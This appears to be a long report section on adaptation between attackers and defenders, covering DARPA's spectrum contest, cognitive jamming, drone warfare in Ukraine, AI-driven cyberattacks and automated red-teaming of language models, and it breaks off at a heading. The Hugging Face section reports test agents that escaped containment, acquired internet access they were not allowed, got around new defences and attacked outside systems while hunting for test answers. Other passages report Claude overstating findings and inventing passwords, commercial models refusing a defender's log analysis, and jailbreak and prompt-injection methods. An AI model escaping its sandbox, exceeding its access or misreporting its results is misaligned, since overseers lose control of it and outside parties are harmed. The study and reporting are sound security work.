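If the band can carry 12,000 packets in a match, a team scores 12,000 by delivering all of them, or by delivering 6,000 while one rival delivers the other 6,000. If all three teams deliver 4,000, each scores only 8,000. The formula therefore discouraged interference that wasted capacity, but it didn't reward equal sharing, and a team lost nothing by crowding out the weaker of its two rivals.

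### A score that protected the weakest team

DARPA's next contest, the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, ran from 2016 to 2019 and focused mainly on sharing spectrum. Five teams played in each match, each with ten radios. Cables connected the radios to an emulator that imitated how signals travel through the air. A separate low-speed channel let teams tell one another where their radios were, which parts of the band they were using and roughly how well they were scoring.

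Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), a report by the company behind the team Zylinium, explains the scoring. Teams earned points each second for delivering data at the required speed and delay. If s₁ to s₅ are the five teams' points in a given second and T is a threshold, team i received

- sᵢ, if every team was above T
- the lowest of the five scores, if any team was not.

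For example, suppose T is 50 and the five teams score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40. All five receive 40. If the leader gives up enough spectrum to lose 20 points, and this lifts the weakest team to 55, the leader receives 70 instead of 40. Once every team is safely above the threshold, the leader has no reason to help more.

Teams built radios that could switch between these two situations. Zylinium's radio normally used as little spectrum as it needed and took account of other teams' requests. It used more of the band when the weakest team's score rose close enough to the threshold, and cut back when that score fell. In one practice match it went from about 35% of the band to 85% and back several times. The radio did this without human help, but it followed a rule its designers had written.

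### Why the radios became aggressive

The scoring changed again for the last round of the final, when only a team's rank in each match counted. A team that jammed everybody would push the others below the threshold and so give all five teams the same score. Embedded Intelligence Research concludes that such aggression led to a draw at worst, and that the rules rewarded "even outright jamming". This is true for a team that expects to come last, since a draw would improve its result. A team in the lead would lose its advantage, so the incentive was weaker than the company suggests. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), another competitor's account, says that no team could win "simply by being greedy", which fits the threshold rule better than the ranking used at the end.

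Late in the contest, Zylinium's builders noticed in practice runs that other teams were taking more than their share of the spectrum. They added one mode that used more spectrum than the team needed, to disrupt rivals, and another that raised each radio's power. They blame their third place mainly on realising too late how aggressive the other teams would be. DARPA quoted Paul Tilghman, the contest's manager, as predicting at the outset that "the team that shares most intelligently is going to win".

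| Place | Team | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GatorWings (University of Florida) | $2 million |
| 2 | MarmotE (current and former Vanderbilt researchers) | $1 million |
| 3 | Zylinium (three-person start-up) | $750,000 |

GatorWings won by one point after finishing fifth and sixth in the preliminary tournaments. DARPA (2019) credits the team's use of reinforcement learning. But in the team's own account, *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, Shea (2020) reports that rivals' strategies changed rapidly in the last few weeks and that the trained program "couldn't catch up". The team switched to an expert system, which follows rules written by people.

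The number of possible choices helps explain why learning was difficult. GatorWings divided the band into 400 units of frequency and time and could assign any of 100 or more data streams to each, giving at least 100⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules. Shea also says the team had too little training data, because each practice match needed the full emulator. The simulations in which a radio did worse as its opponent changed faster had pointed to the same problem. GatorWings met it on real hardware, with opponents that other people were redesigning, but the team published no measurement of how fast opponents could change before its radio failed to keep up.

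Shea concludes that the reward structure drives how radios share spectrum, much as scoring drove patching decisions in the 2016 hacking contest. The things the winning radio could adapt included which channels to jam.

DARPA says the final showed that collaborating radios can outperform fixed spectrum allocation, but its announcement gives no figures for the comparison. Zylinium's builders ran their radio with and without the part that considered other teams' requests and report a very large improvement with it. This is evidence that exchanging information helps teams whose scores depend on one another. The result tells us little about facing an enemy, who would have no reason to report its plans honestly.

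### BLADE and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures

Conventional jamming equipment uses a library of prepared countermeasures. Analysts study a known radio or radar, prepare a countermeasure and load it into the equipment, which applies it when that signal appears again. For radar, this process can take years, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). Radios and radars that run on software can change their behaviour in much less time.

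DARPA started two programmes to move this work from the laboratory to the field. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) was aimed at enemy communications, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) at radars that threaten aircraft. In both, the equipment was supposed to characterise an unfamiliar signal, choose a response and judge whether it had worked.

The last step, judging whether the jamming worked, is harder than in most simulations, where the jammer finds out whether it blocked a message. A real jammer can't detect the errors at its target's receiver. BLADE and ARC tried to infer success from detectable changes in the target's own transmissions. If the inference is wrong, the equipment learns from false feedback.

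| Programme | Trial | What the public statements disclose |
|---|---|---|
| BLADE | Laboratory tests, 2014 | Prototypes faced government test networks that could change their use of spectrum |
| BLADE | Outdoor ground tests, 2014 | The tests took place at an Army site in Arizona |
| BLADE | Flights, announced June 2016 | Equipment on a small aircraft jammed test signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links |
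| ARC | Laboratory tests with real hardware, 2016 | Prototypes worked against unexpected or ambiguous radar signals |
| ARC | Open-air tests | DARPA planned them for 2018 |

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) reports the ground and laboratory tests of BLADE. Intelligence Community News' *Lockheed Martin demonstrates adaptive communications jamming* relays a statement about the flights from Lockheed Martin, the contractor, which says that BLADE countered wireless threats in "minutes, not months" while more than 25 people from government organisations watched. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) likewise calls ARC's second phase a success and says the company would next test against the most advanced radars in the US inventory.

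Very little else is public. None of these statements gives a success rate, the number of attempts or a comparison with ordinary jamming. The performance metrics heading in DARPA's budget documents only refers readers to the list of accomplishments, which contains no such numbers for either programme. The documents list about $23 million for BLADE in 2014 and 2015, and about $91 million spent or budgeted for ARC from 2014 to 2018. DARPA's *BLADE* marks that programme as complete without describing any results. In an interview for AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, Tilghman, who managed both programmes, couldn't discuss schedules or testing techniques because of the subject's sensitivity. He expected the technology to be available in five to ten years.

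It is also unclear from the statements whether the targets learned. A test network that changes frequency may be following a fixed rule, and DARPA's description of the "adaptive" radar models it built for ARC omits how they adapted. The trials are therefore evidence that a machine can respond in the field to a signal nobody had prepared it for, but not that it could keep up with an opponent that was also learning.

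If automated equipment can prepare countermeasures within minutes, as claimed, the effect could be large. Suppose an army fields a new radio every 90 days and its enemy's analysts need 60 days to prepare a countermeasure. The radio works freely for two-thirds of its life. If the enemy's equipment needs only ten minutes, the radio loses its protection almost as soon as it is switched on. The army would then need radios that also change within minutes, which is faster than people in factories could supply the changes.

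### How fast jamming and drone links change in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use many small radio-controlled drones, and each tries to jam the other's radio links. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent quoted by the US policy institute CEPA, says the cycle of adaptation and countermeasure usually takes a few months and sometimes only a few weeks. The Australian Army Research Centre studied the period from 2024 to mid-2026, using interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, manufacturers and specialists. According to the centre's summary of its paper, uncrewed systems have accelerated the cycle of technological adaptation.

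Both sides have clearly lost drones to jamming, but neither has stopped using them. Schwennesen writes in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links "has not broken" Ukraine's small-drone force. Some of the radios he describes change channel automatically, and operators can also change settings by hand.

Most of the other reported changes came from people and factories.

| Change | Who or what made it |
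|---|---|
| A drone's radio leaves a jammed channel | The radio, under rules set by its makers, or its operator |
| Russian units try new frequencies or hopping patterns | Soldiers and engineers |
| Ukraine replaces ordinary cameras with thermal ones on many small drones | Military buyers and factories |
| Russia fits jammers to some long-range attack drones to disrupt the drones sent to intercept them | Factories |
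| Russian forces in Ukraine lose access to Starlink, a satellite internet service | SpaceX, the company that runs it |

Capt. Daine Van de Wall, a US Army officer who worked with the group that assists Ukraine, thinks even this list overemphasises equipment. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying that Ukraine's most significant adaptation is how its units, from brigades down to squads, have absorbed new technology. If he is right, a faster machine would help only an army organised to use it.

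Human decisions can also end a contest suddenly. SpaceX blocked Russian users of Starlink in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. The block required no jamming, and better radios could not restore the connection. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. Russian forces had begun linking drones to one another in relay networks and were looking for other substitutes.

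More automation is coming into use. Kasapoglu, in a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, describes networks that use AI to connect drones, sensors, electronic warfare and human commanders. These networks aren't in themselves evidence of machines adapting to each other, because software that helps a commander choose a target or a jammer doesn't necessarily learn how to defeat a new radio.

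### Satellite-guided weapons that lost their accuracy

Satellite-guided shells and bombs work out their position from signals so faint when they reach the ground that modest jamming can overpower them. A weapon that loses the signal has to rely on its own motion sensors, whose errors build up during flight.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a US congressional committee in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. If both figures are right, the average number of shells needed for one hit rose from 1.4 to nearly 17, so each hit cost about 12 times as much. Russia's extra spending on jamming isn't public, so these figures aren't enough to measure the balance between attack and defence.

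Russian jamming interfered with Ukraine's Excalibur shells and guided bombs. The Washington Post reported in May 2024, partly from confidential Ukrainian assessments, that the United States stopped supplying the shells because so many failed. The shells went out of use, but the maker of a kit for the bombs was able to issue a patch, and Ukraine kept using the bombs.

Jamming may not explain the whole fall from 70% to 6%. Gunners might have used the first shells on the easiest targets, or moved to areas where Russia already had more jammers. The figures were published without the number of shells they cover or a definition of a hit.

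### Escaping the jammer with a cable

In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them in flight, and Ukraine later did the same. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture, so there is no radio link to jam. The textbook game does not include this option, because it only lets the radio switch among ten channels.

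This resembles the permanent removal of a dangerous capability in Nagaraj and Lee's model, because it works however good the jammer becomes. But the fibre adds weight, limits how far and how freely the drone can fly, and can snag or break. Most of what either side knew about jamming is irrelevant to these drones, so defenders have turned to physical obstacles such as nets, and to shooting the drones down.

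The switch is worthwhile if it lowers the cost of each successful flight, which is the drone's price divided by its chance of success. Suppose, using invented figures, that a radio drone costs $500 and succeeds 20% of the time, while a fibre-optic drone costs $1,000 and succeeds 50% of the time. Each success then costs $2,500 by radio and $2,000 by fibre, so the attacker should switch. But if the defender then turned off its jammers and radio drones began succeeding half the time, their cost per success would fall to $1,000 and the attacker would go back to them. Keeping the jammers on therefore doubles the attacker's cost per success, even after the attacker has switched to fibre and the jammers no longer bring down any drones.

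### What open records capture and what they miss

Open records are most useful for dating visible changes. A new camera or a spool of fibre appears in photographs and wreckage, and the date of SpaceX's decision is public. Prices and replacement orders can show what an adaptation cost. Researchers can establish from this evidence that the two sides respond within months and that either may abandon a technology once defending it becomes too expensive.

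Success rates are much harder to establish because both armies have reasons to hide them. Revealing whether a jammer works helps the enemy decide what to change and what to continue. When Russia fitted jammers to some of its attack drones, a senior Ukrainian official played down the change, while a US analyst thought the early results looked mixed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. Neither assessment included a count of how many drones got through with and without a jammer.

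Researchers also depend on people who took part. The Australian study draws on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and Ifri (2026), a French institute, thanks soldiers, commanders and weapons developers for help with its report on military technology in Ukraine. These people know things no outsider could observe, but a manufacturer has little reason to reveal that its product stopped working after two weeks. Successful adaptations are therefore more likely to be published than failed ones, which can make the cycle look faster and more orderly than it is.

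Adaptation by machines is the hardest part to observe. A radio that changes channel leaves no visible trace, and armies and their suppliers keep the software records that would show whether the radio followed a fixed rule or learned from the jammer. People and factories made most of the publicly reported changes, but machines could also have made many small changes that nobody reported.

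## AI in real attacks and real defences

AI developers and security companies disclose more than armies do about how machines behave in an attack. Since November 2025, several have published accounts of attacks in which AI did much of the work. These accounts give a lot of detail about how people and machines divided the work, but much less about whether the AI changed its tactics when defenders reacted.

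### An espionage campaign with people at the decision points

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying operation that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

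Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which included mapping networks, finding flaws, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

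The operators also had to check Claude's results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude adjusted its next steps to what it found in each network, but Anthropic reports no case in which Claude responded to a defender. Anthropic closed the group's accounts over ten days as it identified them, and later extended its detection systems. It doesn't describe how the attackers reacted to losing the accounts, and it could see only their use of Claude. This is therefore evidence of how the defender adapted, but not of whether the attackers adapted in response.

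### Attacks that begin with a patch

A year later, the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a tool that worked without such approvals. The researchers named it exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the tool watches widely used software for new patches, infers what each patch repairs, drafts an exploit and launches it.

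People still set up the tool and gave it access to AI models. They probably chose the victims too, since data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group.

exploit_agent responds to defenders in a narrow sense, because every patch they publish starts a new attack. But it can do this by following a fixed rule. Otto's account contains no sign that the tool changed its methods after a defender blocked it.

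Google's researchers found that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After PHP's developers patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) describes another automated campaign, in August, against users of PaperCut, an Australian print-management product. Attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations.

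In May 2026 Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker does, so no patch exists. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely. Google discovered it beforehand, which "may have prevented that from happening", according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, though nobody can check what the attacker would otherwise have done.

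### Agents that got past obstacles

Several attacks in 2026 involved AI agents that solved problems without asking their operators. In one, criminals broke into an organisation's cloud account and used it to steal login details from others. They planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that the agents did their own troubleshooting.

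In July, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described an AI agent that had received one instruction from a Chinese-speaking operator. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* quotes the agent's notes. The agent got stuck on its first target, estimated that few of the exposed installations were exploitable, and searched for a more widely used product to attack.

Dream, an Israeli security company, disclosed a more ambitious campaign in August. It described a group of agents that planned an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems and corrected and adapted their approach with little human steering. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the incident and said its monitoring units had noticed unusual activity in July. The ministry's confirmation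 of the incident does not establish how little people did. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says the agents took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days.

In most of these examples, the agents adapted to errors and blocked access, which a static target also has. Unit 42's agent dropped a target because of how the target's owners had configured it beforehand, and no defender was reacting at the time. Even so, switching targets could make patching less effective at stopping an attacker. A patch protects the machines that have it, but an agent that can survey ten product families in one session loses little by moving on to another product.

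### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The clearest case of an AI attacker getting around a new defence happened by accident. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its models, which had escaped during an internal test of their hacking ability.

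OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would accept, but they kept going, for no benefit, because they had read online about a stricter version of the scoring.

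No person directed the attack. The agents shared discoveries on an improvised message board and divided up the work, although some refused to take part. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with the 27 June alert reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Gained internet access they were not meant to have | A team at OpenAI noticed, but the response stayed limited |
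| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI closed one route, revoked credentials and rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Regained internet access | OpenAI had restarted the tests |
| 9–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and removed them |
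| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's internal network again | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

OpenAI finished installing the new defences on 8 July, and the agents got around them the same day. That is much faster than the weeks or months people take to adapt in most publicly recorded cases. But OpenAI's staff were repairing a broken service and did not yet understand what the agents were doing. The rebuild had also erased the message board, so the agents may not have known that anyone had closed the earlier route. They could have kept searching and found another opening, which from outside can look the same as learning from an opponent.

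Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. A language model that sorts security alerts helped reveal the intrusion, and other agents then analysed the attackers' records in hours, a task that would usually have taken people days. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. The only customer content the attacking agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests.

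Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but they refused to analyse the records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model it could run on its own computers.

### What the escapes reveal about containing tests

The agents also reached the systems of a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and of a user of another service that Axios does not name. The day before OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion, it described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused that model.

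These cases are strong evidence that a test environment needs to be treated as a possible source of attacks. OpenAI had validated the isolation beforehand, but the agents combined several unknown flaws to escape the environment. OpenAI had also left out many of the protections in its public products. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its public chatbot, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

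OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI had the incident in mind when it improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and staff had seen warning signs for six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

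### Who sees an attack, and who publishes it

The Hugging Face incident is unusually well documented because both the victim and the owner of the attacking models published accounts. But OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some details, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

In most other cases only one side's records are available. Anthropic saw what attackers asked of Claude but not what happened inside every victim's network. Google studied a server the attackers had used, and Unit 42 studied files the agent had accidentally exposed. Attackers who make mistakes are easier to study, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the known cases. It is therefore unclear whether AI attacks are usually easy to detect or investigators mostly find the ones that are.

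Companies that publish incident reports can also benefit from them. Google, Dream and Tenable sell security products, and Tenable recommends one of its own in its account of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic argues in its report that the abilities behind the attack make Claude crucial for defence. Announcing a "first" attracts attention, and Anthropic, Dream and Google have each done so within about a year, using different definitions of autonomy. Victims can have a reason to keep quiet, because they may lose customers if they admit a break-in. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor estimate of how many have happened.

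### Early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release generally. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). The trend would have reached its score around November 2026.

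OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of trend, with an interval of one to five months. This overlaps with the interval for Mythos Preview, so the gap between the two models is less certain than Mythos Preview's jump ahead of the trend. Some people had concluded that the models were equally good. Epoch AI attributes the disagreement to some tests using an early version of Mythos Preview and others being so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

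The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said the latest models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

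But defenders were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a start-up, reports that some small downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted in a large program. A fair comparison between older and newer models would give both the same code, people and money.

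The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools.

Epoch AI concludes that the main improvement in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, likewise says that Mythos helps experienced staff reduce false alarms. In the curl result, four of the five reports were wrong, which fits this account poorly, but the maintainers still considered the number of false alarms low.

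The share of false alarms matters because people still have to check the results, as early users told Axios (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Suppose each report takes two hours to check. If one report in five is right, confirming a real flaw takes ten hours on average. If four in five are right, it takes two and a half hours, so the same staff could confirm four times as many flaws even if the model had become no better at finding them.

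### Where the delay lies

A flaw is fixed only when someone finds it, writes a patch, releases the patch and installs it. AI has made finding flaws and writing patches much faster, but releasing and installing patches still take days or weeks.

| Step | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and submitting a patch | 45 minutes on average | Machines in the AI Cyber Challenge |
| From a public fix to the first probes | 10 minutes | Madhavapeddy's web library, 2026 |
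| From a public fix to a release for users | 2 weeks | The same library |
| From a patch to a surge of attacks | About 10 days | SharePoint, 2025 |
| Fully fixing a flaw under active exploitation | 43 days (median) | Organisations in Verizon's data, 2025 |

Google estimated that, among flaws attackers exploited in 2025, exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch was released. Adding Verizon's median of 43 days to install a patch suggests that a typical organisation is vulnerable to a working exploit for about 50 days, only seven of them before the patch is released. This total is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different sets of flaws and may count from different events. But installation would still be the longest step even if the figures were off by a week or two.

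AI can still increase exposure by shortening the time between a patch and an exploit. The next table shows how many days an organisation is exposed after a patch comes out if attackers take ten days or one day to build an exploit from it.

| Organisation installs the patch after | Exploit ready after 10 days | Exploit ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 33 days exposed | 42 days exposed |
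| 14 days | 4 days exposed | 13 days exposed |
| 7 days | Not exposed | 6 days exposed |

Faster exploits add little risk for an organisation that patches at the median speed, because it was already exposed for a month. They add much more risk for organisations that patch within a week or two, which used to be fast enough to protect them. Those organisations would now have to patch within a day to get the same protection.

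### The case that attackers gain

The number of zero-days that attackers exploit has risen sharply. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if zero-days appeared independently at a rate of 11 a month, only about one month in 400 would have 22 or more. However, they can cluster when one campaign uses several at once, and August may have been singled out because its count was the highest. Investigators may also have become better at noticing zero-days.

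Defenders' discoveries can also help attackers. Every patch from Project Glasswing is a possible starting point for a tool like exploit_agent. By Epoch AI's May figure, the 21 organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025. If a customer's staff could barely keep up before, most of the extra patches will be installed late, and attackers can read them in the meantime.

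Attackers also need less skill. One person familiar with Mythos told Insurance Journal that it needs less detailed instructions than earlier models and finds more flaws. Google's researchers expect more campaigns like exploit_agent's because such systems are easy to set up and extend.

These attacks mostly use familiar methods, which supports those who think the danger is overstated. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was new in its speed and autonomy but not in its methods. Old remedies such as isolating untrusted code, limiting each account's access and replacing credentials often would therefore still help. Tenable similarly traces the 2026 incidents it reviewed to weak passwords and badly configured logins. These findings are a good reason to think that organisations can defend themselves, but a weaker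 reason to think that they will, since many had not applied the old remedies when attackers were slower.

### The case that defenders gain

Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and a fix lasts. The curl result supports this argument. If a much stronger model can find almost nothing in one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, then a program's discoverable flaws may run out, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts. But curl is only one program, most software receives far less attention, and a later model might find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

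AI can also help with detection. Hugging Face kept pace with an automated intruder even though its first choice of models refused its requests. The company advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident, but it doesn't conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards. Another way to address such refusals is to give trusted defenders models with fewer restrictions, as Project Glasswing did for a limited group. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead calls for broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios, but attackers would get that access too.

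Early access helps defenders only if they install the fixes before attackers get similar models. The first organisations received Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by the summer a Chinese developer was about to release Kimi K3, a weaker model that could still complete one of the same attack exercises. Assuming a lead of about four months, a typical organisation would have time to fix a flaw found in the first week. If the patch came out a month later and the organisation installed it at the median speed, the flaw would be closed after about 80 days. On the same schedule, a flaw found in July would still be open when the lead ended.

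The benefit also depends on who installs the fix. A cloud company that finds a flaw in its own service can repair it for every customer at once. But when AI finds a flaw in software that a school runs on its own web server, the school stays vulnerable until someone there installs the patch. French education websites were among exploit_agent's apparent targets.

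## Automated red-teaming of AI models

Red-teaming an AI model means searching for inputs that make it misbehave, and developers increasingly use other models to do the searching. The company that owns the defending model then also builds the attacking one, and can let the two adapt to each other before anyone outside the company sees the result.

### The loop and its origin

An attacking model writes a test input, the target responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge may be a third model or a simple program. The developer retrains the target on the inputs that caused failures, then repeats the process. If the attacker learns too, the judge's verdicts also serve as the attacker's reward.

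In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues automated the search for questions that draw offensive replies, because paying people to write tests limited their number and variety. One language model wrote questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier trained to detect offensive text flagged tens of thousands of the replies. People were still writing red-team attacks on a large scale that year, and Anthropic released 38,961 of them with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

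Most recent work deals with two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user wants forbidden help, so the target can defend itself by refusing. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. The agent has to ignore the planted instructions and still finish the user's task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can defeat the attack by stopping work whenever its data looks suspicious, but then the user's task goes unfinished.

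Developers can test or train a model in three ways:

| Design | Who adapts | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Nobody | The target resists attacks that somebody already wrote down |
| Adaptive attacker, fixed target | The attacker | The target resists this attacker for a given number of tries |
| Joint training | Both | Little, until someone tests the target against an attacker from outside the training |

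### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play attacker and defender in turn. The attacker rewrites a request to mislead the defender, which then answers the rewritten version. The defender gains points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses on these counts. Half the starting requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

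Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender could therefore score zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would send only that prompt and push the average below zero, so no such prompt exists.

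The proof does not show how close real training comes to equilibrium, and "safe" means whatever the judge scores as safe. One outside attacker, which plans over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time against the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, down from 76% before training.

The researchers trained five models from the Qwen and Llama families. This table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The last column shows how often, on ordinary instructions, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

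| Training | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Against fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Joint | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Against fixed attacks, plus ordinary conversation | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Joint, plus ordinary conversation | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

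Joint training produced a safer model than training against fixed attacks, whether or not the researchers added ordinary conversation. The defender that faced only fixed attacks looked better during training because it quickly became almost perfect against them, but it did worse on outside tests.

### Separate models, and how much the moving attacker adds

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) argues against using one model as both attacker and defender, because the two objectives can interfere with each other and a model able to write harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe. Its method, AdvGame, trains separate attacker and defender models at the same time.

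AdvGame rewards the attacker only when it gets the defender to help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. If the attacker instead gained whatever the defender lost, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

Paulus and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that were harmful on two public collections of adversarial requests.

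| Version | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.6% | 31.6% |
| Full AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 16.6% | 5.1% |
| Judge scores answers singly instead of comparing two | 30.8% | 14.1% |
| Latest model writes the training examples, instead of a running average of recent versions | 49.5% | 19.9% |

Compared with a fixed attacker, an attacker that learned during training halved the failures on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Most of the improvement over the original model remained even with the fixed attacker. The design of the judge and the averaging mattered more than whether the attacker learned. When a study compares joint training with an older method, gains from other design choices may therefore be mistaken for effects of co-adaptation.

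In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at OpenAI with a small model from the GPT-5 series. Defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker trained alongside them. Defenders trained against fixed attackers did worse, even when those attackers could refine each attack by testing it on the defender. *MAGIC* (2026) compromises by training one side while the other stays frozen, then swapping them. Paulus and colleagues consider such alternation inefficient and potentially unstable.

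### Fixed tests flattered every defender

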